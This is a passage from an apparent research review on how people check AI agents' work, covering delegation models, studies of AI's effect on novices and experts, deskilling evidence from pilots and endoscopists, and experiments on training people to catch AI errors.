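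The assumption that reviewers fix every error they catch favors the novice. If they instead redo those tasks by hand at their usual success rate, then with the good agent the novice delivers 18% errors and the expert 7%. If the novice also objects to 10% of the agent's correct work and replaces it with their own, they deliver about 23% errors, more than the 20% they would deliver by accepting everything. The novice's objections are still somewhat informative, since they object to wrong work twice as often as to correct work, so it would be better to ask an expert about the doubtful cases than to have the novice redo them.

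The comparison with working alone also leaves out tasks the novice would never have attempted. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub before and after they started using the agent Claude Code. Before adoption, they worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. In the month of adoption, that average rose by 2.5, and the average number of languages new to them rose by 1.2.

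The agent may not have caused all of this, because someone who has already decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an agent. But people evidently use agents for work in which they are novices. If nobody would otherwise have written these programs, a 16% error rate may be acceptable because the other 84% are correct, but if an expert would have written them by hand, using the agent raises the error rate from 10% to 16%.

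### When people choose not to check

In the arithmetic above, each reviewer has a fixed catch rate. In practice people decide how hard to check, and checking takes time. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set out a mathematical model of that decision. A worker chooses how likely they are to delegate a task (*d*, from 0 to 1) and how much effort to put into checking (*s*, also from 0 to 1). The chance that the task ends in success is:

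p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand, p_a is the chance that the AI gets it right, and φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches with effort *s*. The three terms cover success by hand, success by the AI, and success after the worker catches an error and redoes the task. Workers differ in how easily they can do the task by hand and how many errors they catch for a given amount of effort.

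Workers weigh the chance of success against their own effort. Their employer cares about both too, but has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of the effort. A choice that is sensible for the worker can therefore be bad for the employer.

In Huang and colleagues' example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The employer bears 30% of the cost of effort. The following table applies these values to two workers for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5 units. The weak checker catches 17% of the AI's errors at full effort. The strong checker catches 58% at the level of effort that suits that worker best.

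| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (weak checker) | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates and checks (strong checker) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Workers who are good at checking delegate the task and check the result, which benefits both them and their employer. Those who are bad at checking do best for themselves by delegating without checking, because they would catch too few errors to justify the effort, but their employer would have preferred them to do the work by hand. Their choice doesn't come from laziness or a mistaken view of the AI, so telling them how often it is wrong would not change it.

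In this model, the worker does best by either always delegating a task or never delegating it. If delegating half the time beats never delegating, delegating every time is better still, so small changes can cause sudden switches. Suppose the task costs the worker only 1 unit by hand, and the worker can catch hardly any errors. When the AI is right 65% of the time, working by hand is worth 3.5 to the worker and delegating is worth 3.1. If the company installs an AI that is right 70% of the time, the value of delegating rises to 3.8. The better AI therefore leads the worker to switch to delegating, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%.

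Slightly better checking can also lower the success rate. For example, a worker whose task costs 1.25 by hand may be just too weak at checking for delegation to be worthwhile. If their checking improves by a tiny amount, they start to delegate and check moderately, catching about 23% of the AI's errors, and the success rate falls from 75% to 71%.

Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where the employer can observe it, makes such losses less common, while overestimating the AI makes them more common. Overestimation is a particular danger for novices because they can't tell a bad agent from a good one.

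The numbers in the example are invented, and Huang and colleagues present the model as a way to reason about delegation, not as a measurement. To show how the model could use real data, they apply it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician completely matched the expert diagnosis on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, and the AI matched it on 14. They infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on a one-case difference between the AI's score and the clinician's score with its help.

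The example also assumes that the worker is more accurate than the AI. When the AI is more accurate, as it was for the novice in the earlier arithmetic, even unchecked delegation raises the success rate. The risk in the model therefore applies mostly to competent people who check badly or find checking too laborious. Employers who let novices delegate face a different risk, that the novices take over work experts used to do.

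Some records from software projects fit the idea that less experienced people check less. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 sets of code changes written by agents. Developers with little involvement in a project accepted these changes without running any automatic checks 19.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Core developers were also somewhat more likely to edit the agent's code before accepting it (28.3% against 23.5%). But automatic checks take little effort or skill to run, so the difficulty of checking probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and habits and project rules may matter as much.

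In the model, the ability to check is also fixed, although delegation can reduce it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot whose suggestions they had to adapt themselves. The agent sped up the first task, but the students who used it understood their code less well. They still preferred agents for their speed and ease of use.

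### Studies in which AI narrowed the gap

Early field studies of AI at work mostly found that the weakest workers gained the most. The best-known one concerns customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The number of issues resolved per hour rose by 15% on average and by roughly 30% to 34% among novices and less skilled workers, but hardly changed among the most experienced, according to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

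Management consultants showed a similar pattern. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, had 758 consultants do tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the AI, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster. Those who had performed worse beforehand improved by about 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. The paper first appeared in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), so the results describe an old model.

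The researchers also set a business case designed so that the AI would fail, which required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that used it. This resembles the last column of the first table, since most of these consultants could have solved the problem themselves, but some accepted a worse answer from the AI. The averages don't show whether stronger consultants were better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

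Later experiments confirm that AI can narrow gaps between workers, but they also show that productivity figures don't always measure the quality of the work. In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some of its support workers an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Workers with the assistant were faster and received better ratings from customers. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the better ratings did not mean workers had solved more problems.

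The weakest workers' ratings rose most with the AI assistant. The top fifth of workers received worse ratings, and more of their customers came back for more help. Workers handled several chats at once, and those in the top fifth who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues do not think the AI misled them. Experts can therefore do worse with AI help even if they judge its suggestions well.

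Support workers at one company are fairly similar because the company hired them for the same job. To study a wider range of people, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, studied several documents and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. More educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with an assistant running on GPT-4.1.

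Both groups improved, the less educated by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83. The more educated participants kept a small lead, apparently because they used the assistant slightly better, such as by giving it more detailed instructions. The task required no specialised knowledge, so even the less educated participants could compare the AI's answer with the documents provided, which isn't possible for many tasks that people delegate to agents.

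Research on programmers is less consistent. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews an experiment in which programmers finished a small, well-defined task 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, and novices gained most. In another experiment, with tools from early 2025, experienced developers took about 19% longer with AI on large, established projects but believed they had been faster. Alenezi points out that a suggestion is worth having only if checking it takes less effort than writing the code. Experts can often write the code with little effort, which would explain why they gain less even when they check well. The 19% figure is probably out of date, because agents have improved a lot since then.

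### Who has to screen the output

In some settings AI has widened gaps instead. In an experiment by Otis and colleagues, Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business adviser. On average their results did not change, but those who had been doing well did better and those who had been doing badly did worse. Dang and Nguyen (2026) note in *Verified, not generated* that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed.

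Dang and Nguyen propose that such contrasts depend on the "judgement burden", the expertise a person needs to tell good AI output from bad before using it. People who already know the subject benefit most when users must make this judgement themselves, while novices benefit most when someone else has already screened the output or it is reliably good. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied fits this account, because it had learned from the conversations of successful support workers. The business case that the consultants' AI got wrong also fits, because the consultants had to recognise the error themselves.

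Dang and Nguyen also ran a study in a first-year economics course. For half of the course, students received AI-made podcasts, questions and study guides that a teaching assistant had checked and corrected. Marks rose by 2.3 out of 50 compared with the other half of the course and the previous year's students, and about three-quarters of this gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. The share of marks below 30, the boundary that many employers look for, fell by 24.7 percentage points.

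This result is consistent with the theory but tests it only weakly. No students received unscreened material, so, as Dang and Nguyen acknowledge, any extra study material might have helped the weakest students just as much. The students may also have spent more of their revision time on the half of the course with the new material.

Skill at using AI may matter as well as knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. How well people could draw out, filter and check the AI's answers predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Those who did this poorly gained little or were even worse off. However, this ability partly consists of getting good results from an AI, so its link to those results is unsurprising.

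Agents may shift the benefits of AI towards people who already know a lot. A worker using a support assistant reads each suggested message before sending it, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result, which leaves more to judge at once. The economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) leads to a related conclusion, that AI that can only assist people tends to benefit the least knowledgeable most, while AI that can work by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. The model covers how the economy divides the gains from AI, not who catches its errors.

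### Expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on agents. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the sessions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale and judged how the session ended. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if Claude both judged that the user had achieved their aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code.

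| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

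"Trouble" means something visibly went wrong, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit.

These results are consistent with the studies in which novices gained most, because those studies measured how much people improved with AI. Anthropic measured how often people succeeded, without knowing what they could have done alone. A novice who succeeds in 15% of sessions may have gained more than an expert who succeeds in 33%, if the expert could have done most of the work without AI and the novice none of it.

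Part of the link between expertise and success comes from how Claude rated expertise. It based the ratings on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. Suppose two people know equally little about databases, and one happens to notice that the agent has deleted a column. Pointing this out raises that person's expertise rating and may also help the session succeed. The ratings would then be linked to success even though neither person knew more. Researchers would need to test users' knowledge before the session to find out how much of the link this explains.

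Experts' advantage in recovering from trouble might be larger if both groups had faced the same problems. Experts ran into trouble less often, and the work in their troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices' troubled sessions, so they were probably stuck on harder problems.

A session counts as a verified success if the tests pass and nobody notices anything wrong, so it can still contain the errors that a novice would miss. The label leakage in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, for example, might not have made any test fail. Novices' real success rate could be further below the experts' than the table shows. But novices may also be less likely than experts to run tests or save their changes, which would leave some of their successes without firm evidence. The gap in partial success, which does not require such evidence, is much smaller in relative terms.

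Experts also had more to review after each instruction. A typical expert instruction led to about 12 agent actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts may give agents more to do because they can specify the work precisely and check larger pieces of it, but the study did not measure how carefully anyone read the output.

Users' professions mattered less than their rated expertise. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which rules an account reconciliation program must follow, then notices that the program mishandles a month-end case. That accountant counts as an expert in the task, but could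 still miss a security flaw that a programmer might notice.

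## Whether people can judge a task they no longer do or never learned

The accountant who noticed an agent's month-end mistake presumably knew what to look for from years of reconciling accounts. If agents take over the reconciling, the accountant may lose that skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A trainee may never acquire the skill in the first place, which is called never-skilling.

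Giving up a task, or never learning it, could affect a person's ability to do it and their ability to check it to different degrees. An accountant might forget how to set out a reconciliation but still see that a balance is wrong. Reviewing depends directly on the ability to check the work, but how much it also depends on the ability to do the task is disputed. Yet most researchers have taken the AI away and tested how well people do the task alone.

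### Supervising work without practising it

Bainbridge (1983) raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation*, which discussed industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Operators still had to watch the system and take over when it failed, but Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that both jobs depend on. People recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and a once-skilled operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

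Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also called it an "impossible task" to monitor a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, not whether they are right.

Bainbridge also worried about never-skilling, though she didn't use the term. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. Lessons alone would not replace it, because people understand and remember little of what they never use. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

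Some of this applies less to reviewing agents' work, because plant operators had to judge a changing process as it happened, whereas a reviewer can usually reread a report or rerun a program. Some work is also much easier to check than to do. But the points about memory and later generations don't depend on how fast people have to react.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated planes.

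Only two of the pilots ever practised flying with all the automatic aids off, but most still controlled the plane well by hand. Their navigation was worse. All had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it, and only one completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. The pilots remembered how to use the equipment, but some lost track of where they were and what came next.

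Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1971, when they trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but became much worse at thinking tasks, such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults.

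| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but fewer worked out what it was, and many did not respond in time to avoid the consequences. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. If reviewers of agents' work are similar, those out of practice may still notice that something is wrong but find it harder to work out what it is.

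The experiment can't show that automation caused these weaknesses, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots and no comparison group who flew mostly by hand. The more often pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. However, the same correlation would appear if some pilots were just tired or distracted that day.

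*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it only on some days.

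*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

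The drop may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried, but the records didn't show how long they spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible cause.

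The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefits if the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But a change in the patients could also explain the lower detection rates both with and without AI.

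Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they see the whole bowel lining. The study's researchers replied that they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

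A later trial in Norway did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
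|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had detectably improved or declined by the end. AI temporarily helped the inexperienced doctors, but they did not clearly learn from it.

The Norwegian trial had no control group either, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies also counted different things. The Polish study included adenomas of any size. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so any deskilling may have mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths. Overall, the evidence that AI deskills experienced endoscopists is weak.

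### Learning to program with AI at hand

The pilots and endoscopists had already mastered their work, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who were still learning. Its participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

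In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), participants who had used the AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. The paper describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average.

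The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. Shen and Tamkin consider the tested skills important for supervising an AI, so the quiz came closer to measuring verification skill than most research on this subject. The gap between participants with and without AI was largest on debugging. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three against one) and fixed them themselves, which probably taught them what can go wrong.

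Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and identified six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
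| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as people without AI. Those who kept asking it to find and fix errors learned least, even though they took the longest. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the better scores may partly reflect ability or motivation.

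The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one package, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require less participation. Balepur and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot, and their results fit this prediction.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

After using AI, people may also do worse without it because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some had help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

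| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with an AI assistant could get the answers from it, so more weak participants remained in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

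In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half the gap and wrong answers would explain the rest.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The few who had AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, which suggests that some of the differences came from who chose to use it and how.

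Ten minutes of AI help probably didn't make adults forget how to add fractions. People who got the answers from AI had less practice just before the test, and they may have found working alone more tedious by comparison. Getting the answers right didn't affect their pay. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might disappear within hours. If it lasts, it could matter for reviewing even without any loss of skill, because careful checking also takes persistence.

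Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students ordinary mathematics practice, a chatbot that supplied answers, or a tutor designed to make them work through each problem. According to Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, practice scores were 48% higher than with ordinary practice for the chatbot group and 127% higher for the tutor group. But in a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students. The tutor avoided the harm but did not clearly improve what students could do alone.

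People's results with AI are a poor guide to what they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they later did without it. A manager who judges a trainee only by work done with an agent could therefore overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

### When people keep some of what they gained

AI help does not always leave people worse off. Tsipursky reports that in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, workers who had used the AI assistant kept some of their productivity gains during outages. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

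Tsipursky suggests the workers learned because they could revise each suggested reply, see how the customer responded and use that experience with the next customer. Students who copy a complete solution get no such feedback. No experiment has tested this explanation separately from others, and the outages affected one kind of work at one company. The workers kept their gains in doing the job, but this doesn't show that they got better at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

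Cruces and colleagues also gave adults in Argentina a business task, then took the AI away and asked them about the task and the cause of the problem they had diagnosed. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the questions came right after the task and covered the same problem, so they measured what people remembered about it more than whether they could solve a new one.

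There is also some evidence against never-skilling in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who trained without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

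How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill. A student who uses a calculator in a physics lesson still practises physics, but a student who uses one while learning multiplication may not learn much.

The most relevant long-term evidence comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which covers several years of practice in an elite field with supervised tests that ban AI. People who used AI as a substitute for their own work diverged in unaided performance from those who used it as a complement. The study was observational, so people who were already less committed may have been more likely to let AI do the work.

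### From less practice to missed errors

The claim that delegation will make people miss more of agents' errors assumes that people who delegate get less practice, that less practice makes them worse at judging the work, and that worse judgement makes them miss more errors.

People who delegate a task do less of it themselves, but they don't necessarily lose the skill, because someone who reviews an agent's work every day still reads a lot of it. The operators Bainbridge described, by contrast, mostly watched a process that ran smoothly. A programmer who studies an agent's code and traces its mistakes may keep some skills or even gain new ones, but one who approves the code after a quick look will not.

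Some evidence supports the second step, but mainly for people who are learning, whose debugging Shen and Tamkin measured directly. Studies of people who already know their work have mostly tested how well they do the task alone. Looking for adenomas is close to reviewing, because the doctor has to notice an abnormality, but Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

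Other evidence on judgement is self-reported. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), interviews with recruiters revealed signs that they were losing skill in evaluating job applicants. Some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of the job without AI, while others used it to learn new things. In a three-wave survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of people who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. The paper interprets their answers as a sign that they were losing the ability to verify AI's work, even on simple problems. But the survey measured confidence, not errors caught, and people may become less confident because they have learned how hard an AI's mistakes are to spot.

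In experiments, experts often catch more errors than novices, which supports the third step. But these experiments compare different people, so they don't show how many more errors the same person would miss after a year of delegating.

Even if all three steps hold, finished work may not get worse. In the earlier example, an expert caught 70% of the good agent's errors, and 6% of the delivered work was wrong. If lack of practice cuts the catch rate to 50%, that share rises to 10%. But if the agent's error rate also halves, from 20% to 10%, only 5% of the delivered work is wrong. Because its results improved, the company might discover that its expert had become worse at reviewing only when the agent faced an unfamiliar kind of task and made more mistakes.

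None of these studies tests the whole chain, from delegating a task to losing skill at it to missing an agent's errors. To do so, researchers could randomly assign workers to delegate a task or do it by hand for several months, then have everyone review the same agent output with planted errors. They would need to count false alarms as well as catches, and repeat the test after a few days of practice to see whether any lost skill came back quickly.

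### Where future reviewers would come from

Deskilling affects individual experts, but never-skilling could reduce the number of experts. Many people learn to judge work by doing simple tasks in junior jobs and having their mistakes corrected. If agents do those tasks, companies may hire fewer juniors, and those they hire may learn less.

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers will be the first to lose the work that teaches them their skills, as clients ask them to validate AI output instead of producing work themselves. Freelancers learn mainly through paid client work and usually have no employer to train or mentor them. The paper predicts that similar pressures will reach other professions.

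*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that develop new products. Juniors who no longer generate ideas or draft communications may not learn to recognise when an AI's output is wrong. The company may not notice this gap until a new kind of problem requires judgement that nobody there has had to develop. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants that Lenharo describes, worries that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well.

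These are predictions, not counts of lost jobs or missed errors. Shen and Tamkin's results make it plausible that juniors who rely on AI learn less, but novices can also pick up good habits from it, as the support workers did. Companies might also need fewer expert reviewers as agents improve, or find other ways to train them.

If the predictions are right, though, the shortage would appear years after hiring falls. Suppose a company hires ten juniors a year, each becomes an expert after ten years and works for another 20, and nobody leaves early. The company then has 200 experts. If it cuts its hiring to two juniors a year, it will still have 200 experts ten years later, because the people it hired before the cut are still becoming experts. After that, the number falls by eight a year until 40 are left. If the company starts hiring more juniors only when the number begins to fall, it will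 wait another ten years for them to become experts.

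## Training people without expertise to catch errors

Becoming an expert takes years, so researchers have tested quicker ways to prepare people to review an AI's work. Training can teach people about the subject or about how AI fails, and it can build a habit of checking. It can also simply make them quicker to object, even when the work is correct. Researchers therefore need to count false alarms as well as caught errors, but many studies don't count both.

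### Teaching some of the subject

The largest improvement in judging answers came from a lesson on the subject. In Kruger and Dunning's experiment, ten minutes of teaching on logic puzzles made the weakest students far better at marking their own answers. But the students marked their answers right after the lesson, and the puzzles were the type they had just studied. The experiment therefore did not test how long the improvement lasts or whether it extends to other errors.

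*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, Santos et al., 2026) reviewed 40 articles on the use of language models in research. The most frequently mentioned skill was subject expertise combined with oversight of the AI's output, and the articles treated expertise as necessary for judging that output. The review counted what researchers consider important but did not test training.

### Warnings and short lessons about AI

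Teaching people about AI is easier than teaching them every subject they might delegate. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson about AI with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles alongside ChatGPT's recommended answers, four of which were wrong.

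| Group | Rejected wrong recommendations | Rejected correct recommendations | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read about ChatGPT's limits | 51% | 37% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Read only the introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The difference in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second was statistically significant. The values of d′ and c, calculated from the published averages, suggest that the text made students more willing to object but no better at choosing what to object to. With so few students, the apparent drop in d′ is weak evidence that the text did harm.

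Similarly, students who deliberated longer accepted fewer wrong recommendations (a correlation of −0.41) but rejected more correct ones (0.35). Students rejected a wrong recommendation 69 times but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases, which is not much better than guessing among the four remaining options.

A larger experiment tested the effect of telling people to be sceptical. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, on another day, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some separated photographs from AI-generated pictures, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had learned from examples. The researchers told all participants that the AI was good but sometimes wrong, and advised half of them to stay cautious and trust their intuition about possible errors.

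The AI's suggestions raised d′ by 0.89 in the first group and by 0.85 in the group advised to be cautious. Cautious participants gained less from correct suggestions, and wrong suggestions hurt them about as much as they hurt everyone else. The advice worked in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

Other warnings have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject correct advice. They also cite Bo and colleagues, who got a similar result with reminders to verify what the AI said. Those reminders stayed in view throughout the task, and *Interacting with fallible AI* suggests this may explain why they worked when a single instruction beforehand did not.

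### Workshops and courses

Longer training leaves time for practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In small groups, these 76 had predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer from an AI, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with an AI's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the AI needed.

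Trained pupils accepted 52% of the poor prompts, while untrained pupils accepted 67%. When trained pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. Their judgements of whether the AI's answers were correct also varied more with the quality of the prompt, as they should. Their final marks were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

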